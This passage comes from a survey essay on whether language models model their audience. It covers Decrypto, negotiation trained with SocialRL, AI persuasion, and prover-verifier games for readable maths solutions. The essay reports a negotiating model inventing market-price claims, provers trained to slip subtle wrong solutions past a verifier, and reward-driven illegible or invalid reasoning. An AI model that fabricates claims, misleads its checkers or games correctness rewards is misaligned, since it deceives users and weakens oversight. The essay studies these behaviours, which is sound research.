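In another round, the code is 4-1-3 and Alice gives "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". "Two" refers to a plane in geometry, which has two dimensions and is unrelated to takeoff. "Clone" refers to star, because programmers clone and star projects on the website GitHub. AC/DC recorded the song "Thunderstruck", but Eve might well link a rock band to "bass", which is number 2. The hints work only if Bob knows some geometry, uses GitHub and has heard the song. Lupu and colleagues chose them with the likely readers of their paper in mind, which is a small example of audience modelling.

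Bob can also do better by considering what Alice expects Eve to guess. Lupu and colleagues express this as

$$P_{\text{Bob}}(m\mid u)\propto P_{\text{Lit}}(m\mid u)^{\lambda\beta}\,\big(1-P_{\text{Eve}}(m\mid u)\big)^{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

Here m stands for a possible code and u for the hints. P_Lit is how likely the code is if Bob takes the hints literally, and P_Eve is the chance that Eve would choose that code. λ is how carefully Alice picks her hints, and β and ε are the penalties to the team for a wrong guess by Bob and a right guess by Eve. Suppose two codes fit the hints equally well, and Eve would choose the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. With λ and ε both equal to 1, the codes get weights of 0.4 and 0.9. Bob should therefore give the second a probability of 0.9/1.3, or about 69%, because a careful Alice would have avoided hints that made the first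 so easy for Eve to guess.

To compare models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played as Alice and Bob. They then replayed the human hints with a model in place of either Bob or Eve:

| Player | Games won as Bob | Bob's wrong guesses | Right guesses as Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 11 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 16.7% | 12.7 | 14.0 |
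| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3.3% | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| GloVe word embeddings | 0% | 20.0 | 9.0 |
| Word2Vec word embeddings | 0% | 20.0 | 8.0 |

The people had an advantage because each Alice wrote her hints for the person playing Bob. Ten games is also a very small sample. Still, only Claude came close to the human Bobs in avoiding wrong guesses, and the two large reasoning models were clearly the best at intercepting hints.

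The last two rows show simple programs that use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. Alice's program picks a word close to the keyword, and Bob's program matches each hint to the closest keyword. These programs did better with each other than any pair of language models that Lupu and colleagues tested, but they lost every game with a human Alice. They succeed together because they measure similarity in the same or nearly the same way, which doesn't help when a human partner makes other associations, such as with GitHub.

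### Two psychology experiments inside the game

Lupu and colleagues also adapted two classic child psychology experiments to Decrypto. In the Smarties task, a child sees a box of sweets, finds pencils inside, and then must say what they had thought it contained, or what another child would think. In the Decrypto version, the researchers asked Eve, the eavesdropper, to guess the four keywords. In separate prompts, they told her the keywords and asked what she had thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would think. They counted only rounds in which her original guess was wrong.

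One question tests representational change, which is remembering that one's own view has changed, and the question about the second eavesdropper tests false belief. Eve passed the weak version of either test if she answered with anything but the real keywords. To pass the strong version, she had to repeat her original guess.

Most models did well on the weak versions. Llama 3.1-70B, an ordinary chat model from 2024, did slightly better than newer reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and OpenAI's o1 at high effort. No model scored above 10% on the strong versions, but each prompt was independent, so the model couldn't see its original guess. It had to reproduce four freely chosen words, whereas a child in the Smarties task only has to remember saying "Smarties".

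The other experiment measures perspective taking and is based on Piaget's three-mountain problem, in which a child has to say what a model landscape looks like from someone else's seat. After Alice had given her hints, the researchers asked her to predict Eve's guess. Every model except Llama predicted in nearly every round that Eve would guess the correct code, although she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even in the first round, when Eve had no earlier hints and could only guess at random.

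Lupu and colleagues think the models answered from information that only Alice had. If so, the models made the same mistake as those that answered as if everyone in a FANToM conversation knew what had been said. They would also have failed to use their own prediction, because if Alice expects Eve to guess the code, she should choose different hints.

But Alice had to name a single code. Suppose she thinks Eve has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, with the other 70% spread evenly over the remaining 23 codes, or about 3% each. Her best prediction is still the correct code, even though she expects Eve to get it wrong. In the first round, every code is an equally good prediction. An Alice who understood Eve's position perfectly could therefore answer just as these models did. This could also explain why stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords didn't help, and why Llama predicted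 Eve's guesses less accurately than the other models. The models' written answers are better evidence for Lupu and colleagues' explanation, because only Llama pointed out that Eve could do no better than guess in the first round. Asking Alice how likely Eve was to guess correctly would be a fairer test.

The abstract of the 2026 ICML version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still describes reasoning models as "significantly worse at those tasks than their older counterparts". The paper's lay summary for the conference also compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. That comparison is loose, because young children typically fail the Smarties task by saying they had expected pencils all along, and most models avoided the equivalent mistake. The finding that reasoning models do worse depends heavily on one older model from a different company,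 so it can't show that RLVR made the newer models worse.

The reasoning models were better at playing with and against people, yet Llama did better on several of the questions. Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a model can have one of these abilities without the other. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from "functional" theory of mind (adapting to them). The models in Decrypto are also old. Prolific, which recruits people for research, reports that GPT-5 outperformed a group of people on a 2026 test in which the model has to act instead of answering questions about a story.

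### Adapting to an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in two economic games. The study included 2,099 separate agents from four model families (DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and 251 people.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The model or person played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and also considered how its own choices would affect what the employee expected. Some models chose directly, while others first had to predict the employer's move. These are the average payoffs per round:

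| Player | Choosing directly | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | 0.448 |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | not tested |
| People | 0.545 | not tested |

Without being told to think about the employer, GPT-5 did about as well as people and much better than GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 caught up when the prompt asked for a prediction, much as GPT-4o did on FANToM when prompted to use a chain of thought. This fits the view that reasoning training makes models do unprompted what older models could do when asked, although GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways.

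Predicting the employer's move helped even models that predicted it poorly. GPT-4.1 guessed the move more often than chance, while DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, but DeepSeek and Gemini still earned much more than when they chose without predicting. Without the prediction step, GPT-4.1 worked in only 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in 1%, so the employer could easily learn to inspect. Asking for a prediction made them vary their choices. The researchers also set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, which may have made the others more repetitive.

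A player can earn a human-level payoff in this game without thinking about the employer. Sohail and colleagues simulated a simple learner that tracks only how well each choice has paid. With settings fitted to DeepSeek's play, it earned 0.542. They therefore also looked at the order of the choices, and found that a model of a player who anticipates its own influence on the employer fitted GPT-5 best. But that model predicted switches between working and shirking in only 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%.

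The other game, rock-paper-scissors, tested whether players could adapt to opponents of different sophistication. Players had to work out from each opponent's moves how it reasoned. The simplest of the three opponents did not reason about the player's thinking, and the other two reasoned about it in increasing depth. As opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, DeepSeek did much worse, and GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 also did better than people and DeepSeek against every opponent. Sohail and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 on this game.

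They then used a statistical model to estimate from each player's moves how sophisticated the player thought the opponent was. GPT-5's moves fitted the right level for all three opponents. People adapted clearly only to the simplest one. This is the best evidence here that a reasoning model uses what it has learned about an opponent, but it has some weaknesses:

- The models could see the last ten rounds in the prompt, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds.
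- Each GPT-5 agent faced only one kind of opponent. The researchers joined three separate runs to make one "participant", so GPT-5 never had to notice that its opponent had changed.
- Agents whose moves fitted the right level more often did not score reliably higher.

### What SocialRL's buyers learned

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Microsoft researchers Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 directly on live negotiation, using a method they call SocialRL. They trained separate copies on six tasks, which included dividing camping supplies, agreeing on a job offer and scheduling a meeting. In each task, both sides have private information about what they want.

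The reward comes only at the end and depends only on the outcome. For a buyer haggling over a second-hand item from the website Craigslist, it is

$$r=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{list}}-p_{\text{deal}}}{p_{\text{list}}-p_{\text{target}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where p_list is the advertised price, p_deal the agreed price, and p_target the price the buyer privately hopes to pay. If an item is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $209, paying $275 earns 0, paying $242 earns 0.5, and paying $209 or less earns 1. A program can calculate this without judging the conversation, so it counts as RLVR in the strict sense.

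In one negotiation over that item, the untrained model opened at $209 and ended up accepting $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, refused $250, and bought the item for $190. Hua and colleagues report average offers relative to the target and listing price. Converted to dollars for this item, they are:

| Model | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | First offers below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
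| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| After SFT | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

Most of the rise from 3% to 78% therefore came from SFT on example negotiations. Reinforcement learning alone did not improve the untrained model at this task, because the model rarely tried a low opening offer and so there were few successes to reinforce. After SFT, reinforcement learning made the model open lower and concede more slowly.

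These changes look more like a bargaining habit than a model of the other party. Starting far below the target and coming up slowly is a good strategy against many sellers, and a buyer can follow it without knowing anything about the current one. The untrained buyer mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its messages, and SFT cut that to 1.0%. Hiding the target makes sense because the seller could exploit it, but a model can also learn never to mention it without reasoning about the seller. Some of the new tactics were dishonest. References to market prices rose from 3.7% of messages to 29.6% after SFT, although the model had no information about comparable prices and must have made some of them up.

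The effects on other tasks also suggest that the model learned a habit. Training on Craigslist raised its score in another price negotiation from 0.174 to 0.491 but slightly lowered its scores on job offers and scheduling. A better understanding of other people should have helped more widely. Training on job offers helped a little on four of the other five tasks. This may reflect something more general, because negotiating a good job offer depends on finding out what the other side cares about.

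A separate experiment shows that training a model to think about the other party can help it negotiate. Hua and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write examples in which the negotiator infers what the other side wants, acts, and predicts the response. Models trained to imitate the full examples averaged 0.546 on four tasks, compared with 0.500 for models that imitated only ordinary negotiations. Telling the untrained model to follow the same steps lowered its score from 0.454 to 0.353. Among the trained models, better negotiators were better at predicting the other side's next move, but not at inferring its preferences. This is similar to the gap in SimpleToM between knowing what Mary believes and predicting what she will do. Hua and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show that the reinforcement learning had taught the same steps.

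A direct test would change the seller while keeping the item and price fixed. A buyer with a model of the seller should bargain differently with someone who has to sell today than with someone in no hurry.

### Winning without tracking beliefs

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, could separate winning from understanding because they programmed the opponents and knew their beliefs exactly. Their game is a simple 50-round form of hide-and-seek. The seeker wins a point by choosing the same option as the hider and loses one otherwise.

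Qwen2.5-7B first learned good moves through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Against an opponent that reasons about how the other player learns, its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3. But when another version that had also learned to play better was asked what the opponent believed, its answers were less accurate than always answering 50%. This test covered only six short games, and the question format differed from live play.

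A version trained with reinforcement learning looked even more like a player with a fixed habit. As seeker, it averaged +38.3 points against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but only +1.0 against the more sophisticated opponent and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. Xie and colleagues had no scores from before this training, so they can't say how much the training changed the model's play.

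GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's beliefs, which it had to infer from the opponent's moves, were also worse than always answering 50%. But it used those beliefs well when it was given them. When the researchers told it the opponent's true beliefs in a separate test, the share of its choices that matched the best available move rose from 66.7% to 96.3%.

### Persuasion and tailoring

AI is now better than experts at persuading people, at least in text, and this might seem to require a good sense of the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more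 than an unrelated conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come mainly from how much the AI wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

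None of the experiments tested whether tailoring mattered. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, and its advantage held for nearly every group of listeners they examined. They leave open the possibility that a person who hears more arguments is more likely to hear one that appeals to them. An AI could offer many arguments without knowing anything about the listener. It could also have chosen its arguments in response to what people said, and its tie with debaters at equal length doesn't rule this out. Researchers could test this by showing some people replies that the AI had written for someone else with the same initial opinion. If those replies worked just as well, tailoring would not explain the effect.

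In another experiment, people gave Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus when Claude Opus 4.6 made the appeal than when professional fundraisers did. They also rated Claude as more empathetic, but they rated it higher on everything the researchers asked about, so the ratings may only reflect that they found it convincing.

Tailoring may not have mattered much in these conversations. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the listener's own values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

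## What happens to readability when only correctness is rewarded

RLVR on mathematics has no reader to respond to the model, as the other person would in a game or a conversation.

Take a school problem. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, and Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. How old is the father? A model might write either of these:

> Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 5 × 9 = 45. Answer: 45

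> Father 5, then 3, so 15 of A. 3 15 45. Or S first, 9, five of it 45, same. Minus S 36, back 45. Answer: 45

The checking program reads only the last number, so GRPO reinforces both solutions equally, including "Minus S 36, back 45".

This doesn't mean that readability has to fall. Suppose a model writes half its solutions in the clear style and gets 60% of them right, and writes the other half in the garbled style and gets 65% right. The mean reward is 0.625, so clear solutions earn 0.025 less than the mean on average and garbled ones 0.025 more. Training will slowly make the model more garbled. With the percentages swapped, it would make the model clearer. What happens to the reader depends on whether the habits that help the model also help people, and only an experiment can show that. (The same indifference could help explain why coding agents, whose training rewards code that passes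 tests, sometimes write unclear reports.)

### Training for correctness alone

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first measured the effect on human readers, using models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. Their starting model had a little extra training on mathematical text, including derivations written by people, and its solutions were easy to read. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a program that checked only the final answer.

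The model's accuracy rose a great deal. Its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. After about 8,000 steps, the solutions reached the length limit and accuracy dropped sharply.

To measure readability, Kirchner and colleagues gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgments across all the study's models. The contractors could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones when the starting model had written them. They judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and less accurately, making nearly twice as many errors according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The decline was largest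 on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Some of this decline may be due to length, since even a clear solution can take more than 45 seconds to check. The scoring may also have contributed. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the study apparently counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. If so, a contractor who rejected a solution because of a bad step would have been marked wrong when the final answer was right.

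Correct answers with invalid derivations can be common. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial school problems, using only valid derivations. A program can check every step of these problems. On the hardest test problems, which needed more steps than any in the training set, 31.6% of the correct answers still came with an invalid derivation. More than half of those derivations had no arithmetic mistakes, and their only error was using the wrong quantities. These models learned by imitation, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning does. But if Kirchner and colleagues' model also often reached correct answers through invalid derivations, the contractors were better at checking than their scores suggest, and the solutions were worse.

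Training for correctness can also make a model leave too much out of its reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of problem. They deleted the answer from the model's reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

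Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It rose reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. On a task about rearranging a matrix, for example, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. On tasks like this, models that Yu and colleagues trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. The model evidently didn't need the text, and the reward didn't encourage it to keep the text informative for anyone else. The measure slightly underrates some clear writing, because a solution that relies on the question for its numbers could fail. Still, more than half of the tasks showed no decline, so rewarding only correctness doesn't always make the reasoning less useful to a reader.

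### How the prover-verifier game works

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to include a reader's judgment in the reward. Their method adapts the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the idea to interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before accepting or rejecting it. Ideally, the prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them, and no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong one.

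Here the prover was a large language model and the verifier a much smaller one, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier studied correct and incorrect solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and learned to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover practised on a separate set of problems in one of two roles, which the prompt assigned. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did.

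A round normally ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those wrong solutions then went into the next verifier's training data, so the same tricks were less likely to work again. Both models restarted from their original weights each round.

The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

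$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A correct solution suits the helpful role, and a wrong one suits the sneaky role. For an invented batch of four solutions, the rewards would be:

| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
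| Correct but garbled | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Wrong with an obvious mistake | −1.9 | −1 | −1 |

The second row shows the difference from RLVR. The garbled solution about Shawna's father would now lose a point despite its correct answer, assuming the verifier found it hard to follow.

The rule even puts being convincing ahead of being correct. The helpful prover loses only half a point for a wrong solution with a V′ of 0.5, but loses more for a correct solution that fails to convince. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles. They suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles instead of finding mistakes.

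### What happened over the rounds

The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers against it with three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, after the first round none found a way to fool it within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three still succeeded until round 4. The verifier also got better at choosing a correct solution from an equal mix of right and wrong ones.

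The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In OpenAI's examples, a round 1 solution to the problem about Shawna's father includes the error 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, the prover multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic is all correct, so a reader has to check the problem to find the mistake. People also seemed to find the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Its ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they might have been getting tired.

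The main result comes from the larger study, with 75 contractors who had no part in the training. Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for humans to check.

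This worked only with a suitable verifier. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, the prover wrote nonsense. Its solution to the problem about Shawna's father keeps repeating "this means", turns the ages into money, and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause of either failure, but it makes sense that a verifier too weak to follow any solution can't train a prover to write a clear one.

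### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that it improved half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy for readability a legibility tax.

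The experiment may overstate the trade-off between accuracy and readability. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with two prompts, and training it to give wrong answers in the sneaky role may have hurt its accuracy in the helpful role, which fell towards the end of each round. Stopping the correctness-only training earlier would also have given a less accurate model that was easier to read.

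Other experiments have included a reader in the reward without any clear loss of accuracy. Yu and colleagues added a point to the reward whenever the reasoning was sufficient for GPT-4o-mini. Sufficiency rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. The gain remained when they removed restatements of the question, so the model had not merely learned to copy the question into its reasoning.

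In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) even found that accuracy improved. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a random point, between 30% and 90% of the way through, and had a 3-billion-parameter model continue from there. The larger model earned extra reward if the smaller one reached the right answer. After this training, it scored 77.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.2% after ordinary RLVR, and 92.0% on the school problems of GSM8K, compared with 89.4%. The gain makes sense if an orderly solution is also easier for the larger model itself to finish. But neither study asked people to read the results. The two studies show that a model can make its solutions clear enough for another model with little or no loss of accuracy, but human readers might need more.

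Accuracy and readability are loosely related among finished models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of the reasoning of 12 open models and measured how often the weaker ones got the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to the weaker ones (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate and ranked first. These models differ in so many ways that the correlation can't show how RLVR affected them.

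### Separating the solver from the translator

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the same text had to help the model find the answer and help the reader check it. They suggested using one model to reason in any form and a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found some support for this division. They trained small models by supervised fine-tuning on several kinds of reasoning text and had 100 people rate the texts, 25 people per kind. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's own chains of thought were the most accurate, but raters found those chains of thought the hardest to interpret and rated the mental effort of reading them at 4.59 out of 5.

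Kim and Lee built the divided system in February 2026. They trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, for correctness alone and then froze it. A translator based on the same model received the problem and the solver's solution, which it rewrote. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a smaller verifier. In its sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue for a different one. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator lost points for making the mistake convincing.

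These are the accuracies on 1,024 school problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 9.6% |
| Solver after training for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The design almost guarantees that the tax disappears, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator followed 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the ordinary game is also lopsided, since the prover in that game lost far more accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues' prover did. Kim and Lee acknowledge that another main cause of this loss may have been a lack of room to reason before writing the solution.

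Kim and Lee did no human study, so they didn't test the more important question of whether the translations were easier to check. They observe that the translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples is discouraging. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. The untrained translator is wordy but includes the final step, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator lists the 42 books and the 126 books and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator lists the same two numbers and gives 126. The reader now has to finish the problem to find out which answer is right.

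Commercial reasoning models already make a similar division when they write a chain of thought and then a separate reply. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) reported that R1 and two other models often mixed nonsense into their reasoning but then gave coherent final responses. Much of R1's nonsense came from a faulty setup at the company hosting the model. When the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with another host in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the share of R1's chains of thought that a grading model rated 7 or higher for illegibility fell from 20.3% to zero. Jose agreed that the setup had contaminated his results. So R1's training for correct answers did not reduce its reasoning to gibberish, and the unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment may not be typical.

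### One style for every reader

The prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game wrote more readably because its reward depended on a reader. Its prompt also included an instruction to explain the solution so that the user would understand as much as possible, but that instruction alone was not enough. The prompt was the same for every problem and did not describe what a particular user already knew.

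The prover could therefore have learned a single style that suits most people who check school mathematics. Its round 5 solution about Shawna's father looks like an example. It introduces a calculation of Aliya's age, then gives the age as 3, which was already in the problem. That might help a small model or a child. Most adults would prefer the starting model's two-line solution, but training never rewarded the prover for writing differently for them.

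The transfer from small models to people also fits this explanation, since such different readers are likely to benefit from the same general qualities, such as having the steps in order and nothing left out. Roytburg and colleagues found something similar when they compared two weak models as readers. The two models' rankings of the 12 reasoning models by usefulness agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

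The sneaky prover comes closer to modelling a particular reader, because its success depends on what one verifier overlooks. But it learns by trial and error over thousands of attempts, so it can learn which mistakes the verifier misses without representing what the verifier knows. Whether models form beliefs about their graders is a separate question.

A version of the game with two verifiers could test for audience modelling. One verifier might be able to use percentages and the other not, and the prompt would specify which of them would read each solution. The researchers would then give each verifier the solutions written for the other. If each verifier did better with the solutions written for it, the prover would have learned to adapt to its reader. If both did best with the same solutions, it would have learned only to write clearly.

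## How models write for readers who know less than they do

Researchers can test whether a finished model adapts to its readers by asking it to explain the same thing to several of them and comparing the results. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) did this with 98 scientific questions, such as what progress physicists have made in trapping nanoparticles. For each question, the model had to turn a report written by experts into five answers, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. One prompt asked for all five, which indicated that the answers were supposed to differ.

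Panigrahi and August wanted to decide what should change from one answer to the next, so they watched 16 people, mostly researchers, use GPT-5 mini to learn about unfamiliar subjects. One version of the chatbot had a slider for complexity. As people moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter text. With the version that had no slider, 13 people found the answers inconsistent, sometimes with too much information or jargon and sometimes with too little, and seven ended up telling the chatbot what level they wanted.

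The main test therefore measures three things:

- **Jargon** is the percentage of words that are not on a list of 3,000 familiar English words.
- **Information** is the number of separate facts in the answer, as counted by GPT-4.1.
- **Length** is the number of characters.

A model succeeds on a question only if the measure rises at all four steps, from the college student up to the senior researcher. Panigrahi and August also repeated the test with a wider range of readers (a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert). These are the percentages of questions on which each model succeeded, with the original readers first and the wider range second:

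| Model | Jargon | Information | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1 / 18.4 | 31.6 / 51.0 | 98.0 / 100.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3 / 26.5 | 14.3 / 35.7 | 76.5 / 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | 32.7 / 60.2 | 42.9 / 45.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking on | 45.9 / 79.6 | 32.7 / 40.8 | 86.7 / 93.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 / 46.9 | 24.5 / 36.7 | 99.0 / 98.0 |

The models nearly always wrote more for the more advanced readers, but they were much less reliable at adding information. GPT-5.1's 51.0% on information is far better than guessing, because it had to get four steps right in a row, and four coin flips would all come out right only about 6% of the time. Panigrahi and August describe the score as close to chance, but that would be true only of a single step. With the original readers, GPT-5.1 added facts for between 71% and 84% of the questions at each step.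 Its score of 31.6% is lower because one failed step fails the whole series.

The models adjusted their vocabulary least reliably between expert readers. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for the junior PhD student than for the college student on 94.9% of the questions, but more for the senior researcher than for the postdoc on only 27.6%. For Claude with thinking off, the rate fell from 100% to 55.1% between the same two comparisons. There was no such decline for the amount of information.

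This may not be a mistake. A postdoc and a senior researcher in the same field know mostly the same words, and a busy senior researcher may want fewer facts. Giving a child at least as many facts as a teenager is harder to defend, and GPT-5.1 did so on 18% of the questions.

### Asking readers

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked people whether explanations helped, which counting words and facts can't show. GPT-4 answered questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school.

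In one of Joshi and colleagues' two human studies, people read explanations of 400 questions and guessed which of three levels each was for. The majority guess matched the intended level for about 50% of GPT-4's explanations, compared with a third for random guessing. The researchers had also collected explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, using forum posts for the lowest level and research papers for the highest. People identified the intended level of 79% of these.

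Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to be written for high school readers. Some explanations intended for more educated readers seemed to be written for elementary school students, and these tended to answer questions like those on Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple answers. GPT-4 may therefore have chosen the level partly based on the question, even though the prompt specified the reader.

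In the other study, people judged explanations for themselves. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a new idea and the reader could connect it to something familiar. Readers who learned nothing new got a harder version, and those who couldn't make the connection got an easier one. On average, GPT-4's explanations were about 20% less informative than those from the web. Among people with physics degrees, its graduate-level explanations were informative only 19% of the time. Some of these readers may already have known the answers, but the web explanations did better with them too.

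The comparison with the web was somewhat uneven. Joshi and colleagues chose the web explanations themselves, knowing which level each was for. But the study of informativeness used only GPT-4 explanations that people had already matched to the right level, which should have helped GPT-4. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

Neither paper can show what RLVR does to a model's explanations. Panigrahi and August tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on and off, but both modes use the same weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Thinking improved the model's jargon scores by 13 and 19 points and lowered its information scores by 10 and 5. With 98 questions, the losses could be due to chance, but the 19-point gain probably isn't. Thinking may help a model adjust its vocabulary to the reader without helping it decide what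 to include.

Joshi and colleagues used only GPT-4 in their human studies, but they also ran readability formulas on the output of other models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating R1. On a scale where lower scores mean harder text, the Llama model scored 34.4 when writing for elementary school readers and 31.0 for graduates, while GPT-4 scored 53.8 and 34.7. So the Llama model's text for elementary school readers was about as hard as GPT-4's text for graduates. But Joshi and colleagues didn't test the same Llama model without the imitation training, and Panigrahi and August point to research showing that this readability formula is unreliable.

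### Reports from coding agents

In both studies, the prompt specified the reader, but a coding agent usually has to work out what its reader knows. It may spend hours opening files, running programs and changing code, and then report to someone who saw almost none of this.

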